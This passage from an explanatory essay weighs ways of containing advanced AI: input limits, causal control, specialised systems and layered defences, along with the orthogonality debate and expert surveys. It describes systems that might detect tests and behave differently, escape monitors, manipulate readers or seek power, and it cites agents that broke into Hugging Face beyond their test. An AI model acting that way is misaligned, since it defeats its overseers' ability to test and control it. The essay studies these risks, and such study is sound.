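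The estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. Output restrictions were built mainly to stop misuse of that kind, so a perfect restriction might lower the overall risk from AI but barely change the probability of the six premises.

### Keeping a system within safe inputs

Carlsmith divides the practical task of preventing unintended power-seeking into two jobs. The first is for designers to make a system whose objectives don't lead it to seek power on any input in some set X, where an input is any information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended. The second is for the designers and everyone else who decides how to use the system to keep its inputs within X. The second job is unnecessary if X includes every physically possible input, but safety depends almost entirely on it if X is small.

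A rule that people may ask only about cancer drugs is meant to keep the model from receiving inputs on which it might behave badly. It would work if the model behaved well on everything it received in the course of cancer research, and if nothing else could reach it. But a topic is a poor way to define the inputs on which the model behaves well. The model receives journal articles, laboratory results and error messages as well as questions. Documents about tumours could contain a password, which might give the model an opportunity to gain power, or a note that the company will replace it next month, which might give it a reason to. The rule also forbids questions that would probably do no harm, such as algebra problems.

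Testing may not reveal the boundary of X either. Carlsmith recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves. After each mutation, his program tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying until it was over. Ofria then randomised the inputs to make the test harder to recognise, and the organisms evolved to slow down at random, which let some of them pass.

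These organisms had no plans, but a strategically aware system could do the same thing deliberately. A sufficiently sophisticated system might be able to tell whether it was being tested, because a deployed system has much more real influence over the world than a system under test, and testers can't fully remove that difference.

Guarding inputs is one way to use a system that isn't safe in every situation. Carlsmith also discusses controlling the system's circumstances, meaning its options and incentives. His example is a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. An employer can safely hire Bob, even if he doesn't share the employer's goals, by paying him for his work, keeping him away from the company's bank account, and relying on the law to make theft not worth the risk.

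Causal control removes options in the same way. The drug company needs to know only that access to the bank account would be dangerous to keep the model away from it, whereas to restrict the model's inputs to X, it must know which inputs would set off bad behaviour. Denying access protects the company on every input, including those nobody thought to test. This is a large advantage over a rule about topics, but it lasts only as long as the option is actually missing. If Bob were a much better hacker, he might reach the account without his employer finding out.

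Incentives weaken in a similar way. A model may tell the truth because it expects people to catch it lying, but it has less reason to as it gets better at avoiding detection. BoMAI, the system in the sealed room, was an attempt to use both methods. The room limited its options, and the short episodes left it with nothing to gain from influencing the world outside.

### Whether a system able to escape would question its goals

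Containment would matter less if any AI clever enough to defeat it would also be wise enough to have decent aims. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for existential risk overlooks something like this possibility. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, which Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

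Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think they use "intelligence" in different senses. The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, which is the kind humans have, and more of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If the word means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

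They then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to see it as a waste of a life. It would be odd if an intellect that far exceeded ours in nearly every field couldn't reflect on its goals too.

Both premises could instead be about instrumental intelligence. Chess programs have superhuman instrumental intelligence but are harmless, because they take nothing beyond the board into account. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take into account its electricity supply, its opponent's weaknesses and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon compare the limited program to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, and the dangerous one to a general, who may decide to lose a battle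 in order to win the war. They argue that an AI that could widen its view like the general should also be able to ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary superintelligent Go player. People who fear such a player assume it can work out that being turned off would stop it from winning, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet they also assume it never has the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this line between possible and impossible thoughts is arbitrary.

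Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He separates being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone would be bad in itself. But greater intelligence also helps an agent reject false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the Go player judges everything only by how many games it wins, then killing everyone is bad by that standard only if it reduces that number.

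The same reasoning suggests that a system could reflect on its final goal and keep it. In Häggström's example, an AI that wants to maximise the number of paperclips asks whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It compares the two goals by the criterion it has, which is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. It might switch, still for the sake of paperclips, if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it changed its goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10^17 of them if it did.

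Häggström admits this reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes an intelligent system can have a stable final goal of this kind. The assumption would be wrong if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks this possibility reduces the risk without removing it.

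Even then, people might not be safe. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that produced more pleasure from the same matter. Müller and Cannon say there are arguments that human extinction would be the best ethical outcome, though they don't endorse that position.

Häggström seems to have the stronger argument. An AI can think very broadly about how to reach a goal without being moved by reasons unrelated to that goal. But his paperclip maximiser has a single, perfectly clear goal because he stipulated one, and nobody knows whether training will produce systems like that. A system with muddled goals, like those people have, might change considerably, for better or worse, when it reflected on them. Häggström discusses an intermediate possibility in which reflection leads to one of a limited number of stable goals. In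 that case, developers would have to start a system close to a good one.

Carlsmith's argument also depends on a much weaker claim than the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. It requires only that some deployed systems have goals that give them a reason to seek power. To refute it on these grounds, a critic would have to show that such systems will usually correct their goals before they do serious harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face looked well beyond their assigned test, but whatever they concluded about its importance did not stop them.

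Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause very great damage, perhaps a catastrophe. They also say they could be wrong and that existential risk from AI is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

### Forbidding a system to think about its goals

A topic restriction probably could not keep a powerful system from considering its own goals. An output restriction could stop the system from discussing them, but the system could still reason about them unseen, and people monitoring it would lose some useful evidence. Removing the subject from its training data would probably fail too, since a good planner could still work out that being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal.

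The ban might not help even if it worked. If Müller and Cannon are right, a dangerous system might come to have better goals by reflecting on the ones it has, and the ban would prevent that. If Häggström is right, reflection would rarely change the system's goals, so the ban would prevent little. Either way, the ban would not stop the system from looking for better means to its existing goal, which is the kind of thinking that leads to escape.

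Stopping a system from considering plans to gain power would be more useful. Carlsmith thinks this is possible in principle. The program that favours one town might plan very cleverly to send electricity there, yet never consider taking over more computers to do so. Developers will presumably train systems hard against any power-seeking they can see, and this might stop the systems from considering such plans.

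But the system would have to keep overlooking plans that it could find and that would serve its goals, which Carlsmith calls "a delicate dance". People rarely consider murder, perhaps because they have learned not to. But murder also seldom gets them what they want, and he expects that people would consider it much more often where it did. If training did produce a system that reliably ignored plans to gain power, it would have changed what the system was disposed to do, and the system's knowledge of the subject might still be complete.

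### Four threats and four restrictions

A restriction might have to protect people from more than the system's escape. Someone may misuse the system, the system may manipulate people who read its answers, or its owners may decide to release it.

| Threat | Output restriction | Knowledge removal | Specialised system | Causal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a person | Useful: withholds detailed help, though people can disguise requests or split them up | Useful until someone retrains the model or gives it the missing papers | Useful outside its own field, but a drug designer can still find poisons | Limited: the user is supposed to read the answers, though the model can't act on them itself |
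| Escape by the system | Weak: breaking out need not involve any forbidden answer | Some help: the model may not know how its monitors work, but could find out | Strong if the system really can't plan or find security flaws | Strong if no route out remains that the system can find |
| Manipulation of readers | Some help: blocks personal subjects, but an argument about chemistry can also mislead | Some help: the model starts out knowing less about people, but learns from talking to them | Strong against persuasion if it has no skill with language, but its designs may still mislead | Some help: short answers leave no room for pleading, but a false "yes" can still do harm |
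| Release by the owners | Weak: the owners can switch the filter off | Some help: the gap remains until the owners fill it | Some help: the system stays weak in other fields, but the owners can combine it with others | Weak: the owners can connect the system to anything |

The specialised system does best overall, but only by giving up the generality that people wanted to contain. For a system that stays general, causal control is the strongest protection against escape, while output restrictions mainly help against misuse. None of the four restrictions does much to stop owners who want to release the system, because the owners control all four.

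Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain why careful owners might do this. He imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees far cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees don't care about helping humans, but they will design vaccines and cure cancer in return for food and entertainment. When a pandemic begins, people face enormous pressure to ask the chimpanzees for a vaccine. Others then want help winning elections and wars, and those who refuse the chimpanzees' help lose to those who accept it. The chimpanzees gain influence in one place after another until some of them have a chance to take more.

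In this story, each decision to use the chimpanzees has a good reason, and curing cancer is one of the best. Nobody has to open the laboratory door by mistake. The drug company could likewise let its model order chemicals, then run the laboratory, then deal directly with hospitals, while the model continued to work on cancer drugs.

### Pressure to loosen the limits

Developers also have reasons to make a restricted system more capable. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to keep improving the most advanced systems, so any method that relies on keeping them weak may become obsolete. Causal control faces the same difficulty, because monitoring and security have to improve as quickly as the systems do, though people could use other AI systems to help with the monitoring.

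One plan is to build limited systems that are safe enough to use and ask them how to make more powerful ones safe. Carlsmith points out that these systems might not find an answer, and people would then be tempted to build slightly more capable systems and ask those. People could repeat this until they had a system they could no longer control, and still have no answer.

Companies also want to automate factories, long experiments and whole businesses, and BoMAI's short episodes would rule out much of this work. Training a system on tasks with many steps may give it longer-term objectives, even if its designers did not intend that.

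A developer may also have good reasons to loosen an output restriction. Anthropic's customers benefited when its filters began to block fewer harmless requests. A drug company that lost a month of research to false alarms would ask for the same change. But a series of such changes could leave a restriction much weaker than anyone would have accepted at the start.

Some commercial pressures favour caution. Few people would buy a cleaning robot that sometimes killed the cat, and Carlsmith notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft led to about $20 billion in direct costs. Companies therefore have a strong reason to prevent failures that customers can see. This incentive gives much less protection against a system that is useful, passes its tests, and seeks power only when it has a good chance of keeping it.

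### When other developers are less careful

Containing a model in one laboratory, even perfectly, does not contain models in others. Yudkowsky's fifth point in *AGI Ruin* is that nobody can build a very weak system and declare victory, because more and more groups will later be able to build a stronger one, and one of them will. The same argument applies to a strong system behind good barriers.

Small risks add up when many groups take them. If 20 developers each had an independent 1% chance of releasing a dangerous system over some period, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Carlsmith expects developers to differ in how much risk they accept and how well they judge it. Those who spend less on safety may advance faster, and others may then cut back on safety to keep up. Like a polluter, a developer receives most of the benefit of taking a risk while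 the rest of the world bears most of the harm.

One reply is that laws and agreements can bind everyone. Carlsmith notes that drug companies also gain a great deal from being first to market, yet they haven't competed by abandoning safety tests, possibly because regulators, courts and customers won't let them. He adds that countries have mostly refrained from human cloning and that fewer have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. He expects serious AI accidents to bring new rules and perhaps large-scale bans. But he is pessimistic about international coordination, partly because of how countries have handled climate change. Rapid progress in AI would also leave countries less time to learn from accidents.

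If governments agree on limits, they will need limits they can check. Computing power and network connections are easier to inspect than the topics that thousands of employees discuss with an internal model, so an international agreement would do better to restrict computing power and connections than topics.

### When several layers fail together

Since every restriction has weaknesses, developers sensibly use several at once. Suppose that two layers each fail once in 100 attempts. The chance that both fail is

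P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If two layers each fail one time in 100 and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. If half of the attacks that defeat the first layer also defeat the second, the chance is one in 200. If every attack that defeats the first layer also defeats the second, the chance is one in 100, and the second layer adds no protection.

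Layers are more likely to fail together when they work in the same way. A disguised question that gets past a model's trained refusal may also get past a filter that checks the same words. A filter and a missing network cable are much less likely to fail together, because rewording a question doesn't create a connection. So a topic restriction can be worth adding to causal control even if it contains very little by itself. The drug company might use a model without detailed knowledge of computer security, put it on a machine with no outside connection, and accept only molecules from a catalogue as answers.

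Even independent layers may not be reliable enough. If a company runs its model 10,000 times and each run has a one in 10,000 chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 63%. That might be tolerable for an ordinary accident, but Carlsmith compares power-seeking systems with an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. Because a single failure could be impossible to reverse, a building that stored such a virus should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, which nobody expects of a bridge. He finds little comfort in humanity's record with its most dangerous laboratories and nuclear facilities.

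The owners could also make every layer fail at once, because they have authority over all of them. A manager desperate to beat a competitor could switch off the filter, connect the cable and accept longer answers on the same afternoon. Requiring several people to approve each change would help, especially if some of them didn't work for the owners.

### Who relies on which restriction

Few of the people who worry most about existential risk expect containment to be enough. In a 2015 talk that Carlsmith quotes, Bostrom said of a superintelligence kept in a bottle, "Sooner or later, it will out." He concluded that people must build one that would be safe even after it escaped, because it shared their values. On this view, limits on capability are at most a supplement. Bostrom had taken much the same view in a 2012 paper he co-wrote on oracles.

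Yudkowsky relies on containment even less. According to Carlsmith, he sometimes says that developers should build systems that never search for ways to kill their developers, rather than systems that search and find none. A barrier can at best make that search fail, so a system that is safe only if the barrier holds does not meet this standard.

Carlsmith is more willing to use partial measures. He thinks specialised systems, short-term objectives, incentives to cooperate and help from safer AIs may all be useful, and may give people time to find methods that work for more capable systems. But he considers trying to control a strategically aware system that would take power if it could extremely dangerous. He puts a 40% probability on the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build, partly because he is unsure how much such measures will help.

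In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked a wider group of 76 specialists to judge 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and threats to public health and safety such as chemical and biological weapons. One measure, "capability restrictions", meant limiting a model's autonomy, such as its freedom to set new sub-goals or carry out long tasks, and its use of tools such as web browsing. It was therefore mostly a form of causal control and did not restrict the topics a model may address.

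After comparing the experts' ratings and preferred combinations of measures, Uuk and colleagues recommended eight measures as priorities, which included filtering inputs and outputs but not restricting capabilities. Between 51% and 84% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that filtering would be effective. Agreement was higher for reports of safety incidents, at 70% to 91%, and for outside audits before a model's release, at 62% to 87%. Both could reveal that a restriction of any kind was failing.

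The experts had more doubts about removing knowledge. Several warned that people could recover what a model had supposedly unlearned, and one said abilities don't separate cleanly. Some thought a model might recreate dangerous knowledge from safe data. Only 8% rated unlearning as not yet feasible, but that was the second-highest share among the 27 measures.

These ratings are better evidence about misuse and damage to society than about loss of control, because none of the four risks was an AI seeking power for itself. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw them, so the ratings leave out most of the problems of competition and loosened limits. Only a quarter of the people they approached completed the survey, and 7.9% of those who did worked in industry.

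More recent plans, such as Google DeepMind's in 2025 and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, match each restriction to a threat, using refusals mainly against malicious users and monitoring against the model itself. Aguirre would rather have the law discourage developers from building systems that need so much containment.
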